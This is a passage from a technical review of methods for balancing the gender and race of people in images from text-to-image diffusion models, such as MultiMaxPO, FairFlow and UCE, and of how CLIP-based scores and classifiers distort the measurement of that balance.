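For $k > 1$ this has a single maximum, at equal shares. The gain from raising a share slightly is $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$ per unit of share, so with $k = 5$ an extra percentage point adds about 26 times as much for a group at 3% as for one at 57%.

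Training used 1,080 prompts about the face of "a person" in various styles and settings, with perceived race classified by CLIP. The test used 200 occupation prompts that were not in the training set. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Fairness Score for race rose from 0.494 to 0.771 as measured by FairFace, a separate classifier, while text alignment stayed at about 0.22. The share of faces that FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 27%, and the Black share rose from 3% to 8%. On FLUX.1-dev, the score rose from 0.387 to 0.581, with considerable variation between training runs. Fooling the classifier seems less of a concern here than with the tuned U-Net, because the score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.695, on the Stable Diffusion images to which CLIP, FairFace and a vision-language model all gave the same label.

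These scores are pooled across occupations, however, and the images for individual prompts are much less balanced. If every occupation had the pooled shares of the trained Stable Diffusion model, a batch of 16 images would show about 4.6 of the five race categories on average, and about 65% of batches would show all five. The actual figures are 3.7 categories and 19% of batches, up from 3.3 and 9% before training. So a good part of the pooled gain must come from different occupations leaning towards different groups. The MultiMaxPO results are strong evidence that retraining the network can shift the overall mix with the embeddings fixed, but rather weak evidence that retraining balances the images for any one prompt.

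The method also works only for groups that the model already draws. A group that makes up 1% of the model's images appears in about 15% of 16-image batches, and one that makes up 0.1% appears in under 2%, so training rarely has an example to reinforce.

### Steering the image tokens

FairFlow, the repair that Chen and colleagues built on their causal tracing, changes neither the weights nor the text tokens that enter the network. For each attribute and each of the layers that the tracing picked out, it learns one vector $c_l$. Training runs the network on pairs such as "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and adjusts the vectors until adding them to the image tokens in the first run gives features and predictions like those of the second. A penalty on the length of the vectors discourages them from also picking up differences in background or lighting. When generating, FairFlow replaces the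 image features $h_l$ with

$$\tilde{h}_l = \frac{\|h_l\|}{\|h_l + \alpha c_l\|}\,(h_l + \alpha c_l),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction restores the features' original length, which keeps them closer to what later layers normally receive. An operator can set the target shares by choosing how often to apply each direction.

Chen and colleagues learned the vectors from 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others. They also ran FairImagen, which projects the prompt embedding and adds noise.

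| Model and attribute | Unmodified | FairImagen | FairFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, gender | 0.084 | 0.236 | 0.600 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, gender | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.597 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, race | 0.176 | 0.218 | 0.656 |

The Fairness Scores come from the DeepFace classifier, with six images per prompt. The unmodified models' low scores suggest that the scores are averages over prompts. In that case, 0.600 is better than it looks, because a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average only about 0.69 with six images. Correcting the image tokens therefore improved balance far more than this correction to the embedding did on the same unseen occupations. Text alignment fell by less than 2% in all four cases.

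FairFlow can push one image towards women and the next towards men, which helps balance the images. The random pushes to the embedding can do the same, but FairFlow applies its push after the text encoder.

### Guidance from the network's own features

An older approach guides a whole batch of images at once. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) trains a linear classifier to predict perceived gender while the image is still noisy, using features from the U-Net's bottleneck, where the image grid is smallest. During sampling, the method averages the classifier's predictions over a batch and adjusts the features to bring that average closer to the target shares. It mostly changes images near the classifier's boundary, which need the smallest adjustment. The text encoder and the U-Net's weights stay fixed.

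For two groups, the study's discrepancy measure equals $\sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the average predicted share of one group. For "a photo of a doctor" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the measure fell from 0.355 to 0.015, or from a split of about 75/25 to 51/49. For firefighters, it fell from 0.235 to 0.093, or from about 67/33 to 57/43.

Later results for the method, from a different test on occupation prompts, are weaker. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) lists published figures in which the method lowered the discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.222 for gender but only from 0.558 to 0.544 for race. The paper's own method reached about 0.20 for gender, age and race, which for two groups is still a split of about 64/36. It predicts where the finished image will lie in the embedding space of an image-text model, and the user names the attribute in short sentences, so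 it needs no labelled images.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) introduces SelfDebias, a method that doesn't require naming the attribute to balance. It generates 2,000 images for a prompt, learns to predict each image's CLIP embedding from the bottleneck features, and sorts the predictions into clusters. For faces, the two main clusters correspond roughly to men and women. Guidance then pushes each new batch towards clusters of equal size. Vardhana and colleagues state that they never update the U-Net, the image decoder or the text encoder. Gender discrepancy for faces fell from 0.317 to 0.009.

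### Editing the layers that read the embedding

Two methods from 2023, TIME and UCE (Unified Concept Editing), change the cross-attention weights, according to Shen et al. and Vardhana et al. Editing the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ can give "nurse" new keys and values without changing the prompt embedding $y$.

Such an edit becomes harder as two embeddings get closer. Let $n$ and $f$ be the vectors for "nurse" and "female nurse", and suppose that the edit $\Delta W$ should change the value for "nurse" by $\Delta v$ without changing the value for "female nurse". Then $n\,\Delta W = \Delta v$ and $f\,\Delta W = 0$, so $(n - f)\,\Delta W = \Delta v$ and

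$$\|\Delta W\| \ge \frac{\|\Delta v\|}{\|n - f\|} .$$

At a distance of 0.23, the edit must be at least 4.3 times as large as the change it produces, and at 0.01 it must be at least 100 times as large. If the vectors coincide, no edit works. This is the same trade-off as in Theorem 4.5, where a smaller distance requires a larger $L$.

The table shows how far the gender split for four occupations deviated from an even split, which is 0. Vardhana and colleagues took the figures for TIME and UCE from the UCE paper, so the comparison with SelfDebias is rough.

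| Occupation | Unmodified | TIME | UCE | SelfDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

UCE did much worse in Shen and colleagues' test, where it lowered the average gender score for 50 occupations only from 0.67 to 0.59. The better result covered only four occupations, and the edit may have been tuned with them in mind.

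The claim that balanced images require an unbiased prompt embedding is informative only if "prompt embedding" means the encoder's output. If the term also covered what an edited layer computes from that output, the embedding could count as unbiased whenever $yW_V$ resembled the value of a neutral vector. Almost any successful repair would then count as a repair of the embedding, and the claim would be nearly circular.

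### Do the repairs contradict Theorem 4.5?

Balanced images from the tuned U-Net, MultiMaxPO, TIME and UCE don't contradict the theorem. The theorem rules out balance within a radius that depends on the score function's $L$, and all four replace the score function. The theorem still applies to the new network, but with that network's own $L$, so balanced images imply only that "nurse" lies outside the new radius.

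That is easy to satisfy for a skew of ordinary size. In the CLIP measurements by Kuchlous and colleagues, "nurse" is 0.23 from "female nurse" and 0.31 from "male nurse". An even split requires a total variation of about 0.5 between the images for "nurse" and those for "female nurse". The bound in the proof, $Ld\sqrt{T/2}$, must be at least that large, so with $T = 1$ the network needs an $L$ of at least 3.1. But "male nurse" and "female nurse" are at most 0.54 apart, so any network that draws them as clearly different people already needs an $L$ of at least 2.6. The theorem therefore requires only a slightly larger $L$ for balancing nurses than for following the two attributed prompts.

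FairFlow and the guidance methods fall outside the theorem for a different reason. The proof compares two prompts that pass through the same score function, but in these methods the score also depends on another input, such as the chosen direction or the rest of the batch. If a system steers "nurse" but not "female nurse", the two prompts pass through different score functions, and the images could be balanced even if the embeddings were identical. The system would then need another way to recognise a neutral prompt, such as reading its words. A retrained network without that extra information couldn't tell the two prompts apart.

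None of the studies describes a prompt whose embedding nearly matches that of an attributed prompt, so none of them tests the theorem itself.

### The same distances before and after

The stronger claim, that balance requires equal distances, holds up less well. When Shen and colleagues trained only the U-Net, the encoder's output for every prompt, and so every distance between prompts, stayed the same. Yet the average split went from about 84/16 to 61/39. For any occupation that became balanced, either equal distances had allowed skewed images before training, or unequal distances allowed balanced images after it.

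Only the second possibility refutes the claim that equal distances are *necessary*, so the distances need to be measured. Measuring them would take little compute, since it requires only the text encoder and no new images. Chen and colleagues' comparison of text features inside Stable Diffusion 3 can't replace this measurement, because it gives no distances for the encoder's output.

We can combine two studies instead. In Kuchlous and colleagues' CLIP measurements, the distances to the male and female versions are about 0.28 and 0.33 for "teacher" and about 0.28 and 0.31 for "librarian". UCE reduced the deviation for these occupations to 0.06 and 0.07, respectively, as the table above shows. Of the two successful methods, UCE is the better example because it produces one fixed network and images that don't depend on the rest of a batch. If the measurements used the same CLIP model as Stable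 Diffusion 1.5, or one that is skewed in the same direction, then both prompts have unequal distances but produce images split nearly evenly between men and women.

The evidence is limited because the studies may have worded their prompts differently and the leans are mild. But even if distances of 0.28 and 0.31 are close enough to count as equal, they don't prevent a severe skew, since the unmodified model produced a deviation of 0.86 for librarians with the same embedding.

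This argument applies only partly to *LightFair*'s version of the claim. *LightFair* measures distances to pictures generated from the attributed prompts, and those pictures can change when the U-Net changes. Testing the claim would require generating new pictures with the repaired network and measuring the distances again.

### Do the repairs hold up on new prompts?

A defender of the necessity claim can reply that these methods only compensate for the skew. On this view, the biased embedding still pushes the images toward one group, and the correction may not exactly offset that bias on prompts not used to develop it.

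If compensation works, images can be balanced while the embedding stays skewed, so this argument doesn't show that changing the embedding is necessary. Whether compensation transfers to new prompts is still worth testing, and most of the results above already come from unseen occupations. FairFlow transferred from 30 occupations to 100 new ones. Parihar and colleagues trained their classifier on images from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and it still worked for doctors. The SelfDebias results for librarians and teachers used clusters from the prompt "a photo of a person". There is also little sign that changing the embedding transfers better. On the same 50 unseen occupations, Shen and colleagues' tuned encoder and tuned U-Net scored almost the same.

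New wording causes more trouble than new occupations. Onoda and colleagues' main test prompts were worded much like the training prompts. They also tried three other templates with the same 200 occupations, in single runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Prompt | Unmodified | After MultiMaxPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.277 |
| "a professional headshot of a …" | 0.332 | 0.448 | 0.116 |
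| "a portrait of a …" | 0.458 | 0.571 | 0.113 |
| "a candid photo of a … at work" | 0.558 | 0.667 | 0.109 |

The gain in the FairFace score for race shrinks by about 60% but doesn't vanish.

The defender's strongest evidence is the gender result on FLUX.1-dev, where MultiMaxPO training on prompts about "a person" left the Fairness Score on occupation prompts at 0.70. The unmodified model drew 91% women for a sample of the training prompts but 65% men for the occupations, so training rewarded drawing more men, which is the wrong correction for most of the occupations. A competing method with a reward based on group counts raised the share of men in occupation images to 71%. We would expect these results if training teaches the model to shift gender in one direction rather than to balance it in general.

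Training on 200 other occupations instead raised the pooled score to 0.795, but only 56% of the test occupations had both men and women among their 16 images, up from 52%. For the other 44%, every image in which the classifier found a face showed the same gender.

Nurses are also difficult to balance with guidance. d'Audiffret and colleagues report that male nurses remain hard to generate on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because guidance can only push towards images that the model can produce. The prompt "male nurse" would normally be enough to get one, so the obstacle lies in how the network responds to the embedding of "nurse". The cause could be that embedding's female lean or training pictures that mostly show women.

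## Do biased embeddings also distort the measurement of balance?

Most of the results so far rely on software to rate how well an image matches its prompt or to label the gender or race of the person in it. CLIP is often used for both, so a skew in its embeddings can distort the reported results even when it doesn't affect the images.

### How CLIPScore favours one group

CLIPScore rates an image by the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, and counts negative values as zero. Kuchlous and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 1. With $e_P$ for the text encoder and $e_I$ for the image encoder, the score of image $i$ for prompt $b$ is

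$$s(b, i) = \frac{\cos(e_P(b),\, e_I(i)) + 1}{2} .$$

A model's score for a prompt is the average over its images. If images of women average $s_F$ and images of men average $s_M$, a model that draws a share $p$ of women scores

$$p\, s_F + (1 - p)\, s_M .$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so unless the two averages are equal, a model that draws only one group gets the highest score.

Kuchlous and colleagues tested whether they are equal by comparing each of a set of Google Images photographs of male and female doctors and nurses with both job titles.

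| Prompt | Similarity to photos of men | Similarity to photos of women |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 |

If the photographs of men had simply been better pictures, they would have scored higher for both prompts. Instead the order reversed, which points to a bias in CLIP. (The similarities are much higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that other studies report for CLIP, so they are probably rescaled. Multiplying by a constant would not change the percentages below.)

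The paper states that a model drawing only male doctors and only female nurses scores over 5% higher than a balanced one, but its table shows a smaller advantage. A balanced model would average 0.790 for "doctor" and 0.8025 for "nurse", so the one-sided model scores 1.3% higher for "doctor" and 3.8% higher for "nurse". The 5% figure fits a comparison with a model that draws only female doctors and only male nurses.

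Two occupations and a hand-picked set of photographs are limited evidence, but a larger audit supports the same conclusion. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and other scoring models on sets of images that differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. For occupation prompts, the scores correlated with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. CLIP also generally ranked photos of Black people below those of other groups.

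Such a score can also change the images, because developers use it to select or improve them. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of fast image generators to raise the score for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". When CLIP provided the score, more than 26% of the images first labelled female were labelled male afterwards.

This bias matters for debiasing results because many studies use CLIP to check that their corrected images still match the prompt. Based on the Google photographs, a method that turns an all-female set of nurses into an even split would lose almost 4% in CLIPScore even if every new image were just as good. Small reported losses may be an artefact of this bias, but it is probably far too small to explain the 30% losses that Onoda and colleagues measured for FairImagen and Weak Guidance.

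CLIP-I, a related measure, has a more obvious problem. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) uses it to compare each corrected image with the image the original model generates from the same noise. Changing some of the women to men will usually lower that similarity, even if the method works well.

A steady CLIPScore isn't evidence of steady demographics either. In tests of image captioning, *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the average score moved by at most 0.67 points (averages lie between 25 and 35) while gender bias shifted substantially.

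### When is an alignment score fair?

Kuchlous and colleagues borrow a definition from the theory of fair classifiers. Let $s^*(b, i)$ be the true degree to which image $i$ matches prompt $b$, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of image sets, such as pictures of male nurses and pictures of female nurses. The score $s$ is $(\mathcal{C}, \alpha)$-multiaccurate for $b$ if

$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{i \sim I}\big[ s^*(b, i) - s(b, i) \big] \Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every set } I \text{ in } \mathcal{C} .$$

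The score may be wrong about individual images, but its average error on each group can't exceed $\alpha$. Checking this requires true scores, in practice human ratings of a fixed set of images.

The property is useful because of Theorem 5.2. Suppose the pictures of each group match the prompt equally well on average, with a true mean of $\bar{s}$. A model that draws from these sets then gets an expected score within $\alpha$ of $\bar{s}$, whatever share it gives each group, because its expected score is a weighted average of the group averages, and each of those is within $\alpha$ of $\bar{s}$. The expected scores of two models with different shares can therefore differ by at most $2\alpha$.

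An invented example shows what happens when $\alpha$ isn't small. Suppose that a score overrates female nurses by 0.03 and underrates male nurses by 0.03. One model draws only women, and its images have a true alignment of 0.80. Another draws men and women equally, and all its images have a true alignment of 0.82. The first model scores 0.83. The second scores

$$\tfrac12 (0.82 + 0.03) + \tfrac12 (0.82 - 0.03) = 0.82 ,$$

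so the balanced model loses although each of its images is better.

Theorem 5.3 gives a way to test whether an embedding meets the definition. If $s$ is multiaccurate and two groups have equal true averages, their average cosine similarities to the prompt differ by at most $4\alpha$. This is because both groups' average scores lie within $\alpha$ of the same number, so they differ by at most $2\alpha$, and a difference in score corresponds to twice that difference in cosine similarity. Taken at face value, the gap of 0.061 for "nurse" means that $\alpha$ is at least 0.015.

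Theorem 5.4 tries to reach a similar conclusion from the text embeddings alone. It adds the assumption that every image of group $\ell$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the attributed prompt $a_\ell + b$. Replacing an image vector by the vector for its attributed prompt then changes the cosine by at most $\varepsilon$. Doing this for two groups gives

$$\big| \cos(e_P(b), e_P(a_\ell + b)) - \cos(e_P(b), e_P(a_{\ell'} + b)) \big| \le 4\alpha + 2\varepsilon .$$

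Nearly equal distances are a necessary condition here for a fair score, but not for balanced images. The added assumption almost never holds. In CLIP's text embeddings, the two similarities for "nurse" differ by 0.022, so the theorem shows a bias only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.011, which requires a cosine similarity of about 0.9999 between an image and its attributed prompt. At a typical similarity of 0.3, the distance is about 1.2, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

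Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, also provide direct evidence against inferring one kind of bias from the other. They ran association tests on CLIP's text and image embeddings separately and found that gender and science were strongly associated in the text embeddings, but weakly and in the opposite direction in the image embeddings. It is therefore safer to compare prompts with actual pictures, as Theorem 5.3 requires.

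Multiaccuracy is a fairly weak guarantee. Suppose true alignment is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for images of both men and women, and a score is exactly right for images of men but gives every image of a woman 0.5. The score's average error is zero for both groups. Yet a good image model mostly produces images with true alignment above 0.5, so its images of men would outscore its equally good images of women. Kuchlous and colleagues therefore also define multicalibration, which limits the average error separately at each level of true alignment.

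### Scoring against attributed prompts

Their practical proposal, subclass-score, compares each image with every attributed prompt and keeps the best match:

$$s_{\text{sub}}(b, i) = \max_{\ell}\, s(a_\ell + b,\, i) .$$

A picture of a male nurse is scored on its similarity to "male nurse", so the score no longer depends on "nurse" being nearer to pictures of women. On the Google photographs, this score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed, for both "doctor" and "nurse". A second proposal, which averages the image vectors and then compares the average with the neutral prompt, was about as biased as the standard method.

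Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, found a pattern that supports using attributed prompts such as "a female sheriff". Images that their method had changed from men to women scored higher against the attributed prompt than against the neutral one, while images that still showed men tended to score higher against the neutral prompt. The average CLIPScore over eight occupations rose from 28.65 to 28.76 after the changes, but this comparison isn't like for like because they scored the changed images against the attributed prompts.

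Subclass-score doesn't guarantee multiaccuracy. Pictures of women might match "female nurse" better than pictures of men match "male nurse", which would bring the original problem back. Androgynous figures may also lose points because they match neither prompt well. Someone also has to choose the attributes, and for "a German soldier in 1943", a list of racial groups would let historically wrong images score as well as accurate ones.

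Even a perfect subclass-score would measure only alignment. It would score an all-female set of nurses the same as an evenly split one, so measuring balance still requires labels.

### How much the labels depend on the judge

An accurate classifier can still give a misleading picture of the shares. As *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out, the error depends on the accuracy for each group and not only on the average. If a classifier is right about a fraction $r_F$ of women and $r_M$ of men, the share of women it reports is

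$$\hat{p} = r_F\, p + (1 - r_M)(1 - p) .$$

A classifier that correctly labels 98% of images of women ($r_F = 0.98$) and 85% of images of men ($r_M = 0.85$) would label 56.5% of the images in an evenly split set as women, and 15% in a set with no women.

Errors this large occur in classifying race. When Onoda and colleagues tested their CLIP classifier on labelled photographs of faces, it classified 212 of 500 White people as Latino and only 258 as White. At those rates, a set of images showing only White people would get a Fairness Score of about 0.33 instead of 0.

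CLIP can also affect several parts of the same study. Lee and Kim changed the output of a CLIP text encoder, used another CLIP model to label gender, and then measured alignment with CLIPScore. Onoda and colleagues used CLIP as one of the text encoders, the training reward, one of the judges and the measure of text alignment. They also measured quality with PickScore, which is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, according to *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025). If all these models share an error, training can exploit it without any of the measurements revealing it.

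Onoda and colleagues guard against this by adding two judges that were not used in training, the FairFace classifier and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the Fairness Score for race on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Within each row, the judges evaluated the same images.

| Method | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Reward for single images | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
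| FairImagen | 0.446 | 0.320 | 0.516 |
| Reward based on group counts | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

The unmodified model's score ranges from 0.286 to 0.494 depending on the judge. That range is wider than most of the differences between methods, so scores from papers with different judges can't be compared. Comparisons under one judge are more reliable. The top three methods keep their order in every column, although the order of the bottom three changes. The gains from MultiMaxPO are smallest under CLIP, the judge it trained against, whereas we would expect them to be largest there if it had mainly learned to exploit CLIP's errors.

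The judges often disagreed about individual images. For the unmodified model, Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges was 0.37 to 0.45. All three judges agreed on 53% to 80% of the images that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but on 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. Claims about these last two groups, such as the rise in Indian faces under Weak Guidance, are therefore much less certain than claims about the overall score.

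Gender is usually easier to label. On FLUX.1-dev, the CLIP and FairFace labels matched for about 98% of images. But unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had an almost perfect gender balance score of 0.986 with CLIP's labels and only 0.823 with FairFace's. The smaller group therefore makes up 49% of the images by CLIP's labels and 41% by FairFace's. FairFace skipped the 4% of images in which it found no face, but this could explain only about two percentage points of the eight-point difference.

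High agreement between judges doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. In the comparison of text encoders by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o and InternVL3 agreed on 91% of labels, yet FLUX.1 Kontext and SANA 1.5 swapped places in the two judges' rankings. The ranking also depends on the categories. When the team divided age into young, middle-aged and older adults, SANA's bias score was 0.685, slightly below those of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, two of the systems it was supposed to be more biased than.

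Human labels of generated images would help to settle which judge is nearest the truth. Onoda and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Balanced compared with what?

Even if every face were labeled correctly, measuring balance would require a target. The Fairness Score's target is an equal share for each group, so it depends on how people are divided into groups. Onoda and colleagues merge FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian classes and drop its Middle Eastern class. With the resulting five categories, the target for Asian faces is 20%. With FairFace's original seven, the two Asian classes would have a combined target of 29%, and Middle Eastern faces would have a target of 14%.

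Real-world shares avoid that problem, since they can follow whatever categories the statistics use. But they differ between countries and change over time, and using them as the target means reproducing any existing imbalance. CLIPScore favours neither target, even though its scores track employment figures. The score changes linearly with the share of women, so the best result for nurses comes at 100% women, not at the 87% in US statistics.

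A method built for equal shares doesn't switch easily to another target. MultiMaxPO can give groups different weights, but the resulting shares also depend on $k$, the number of images it compares at a time. For two groups with weights $w_F$ and $w_M$, the formula that Onoda and colleagues derive for the best possible result reduces to

$$\frac{p_F}{p_M} = \left( \frac{w_F}{w_M} \right)^{1/(k-1)} .$$

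Weighting women 6.7 times as heavily as men gives 87% women at $k = 2$ but only 62% at $k = 5$.

For some prompts, neither equal shares nor current statistics are a sensible target. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context, and Onoda and colleagues use equal shares only for prompts that leave appearance open, such as those that name only an occupation. Equal shares are a reasonable default there, because the word "nurse" doesn't favour either gender. A prompt about a particular time, place or institution needs its own target, which none of the automatic scores described here can provide.

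Whatever the target, it has to apply to each prompt separately, because pooled shares can be equal even when every occupation is one-sided.

Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods. When Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on occupation prompts, MultiMaxPO had a higher pooled gender score than the reward based on group counts (0.795 compared with 0.762). But the count-based method produced both men and women for 61% of the test occupations, five percentage points more than MultiMaxPO. The ranking also reversed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten combinations of race and gender. MultiMaxPO had a much higher pooled score than the single-image reward (0.746 compared with 0.557), but its batches of 16 images contained slightly fewer of the ten combinations on average (4.62 compared with 4.73).
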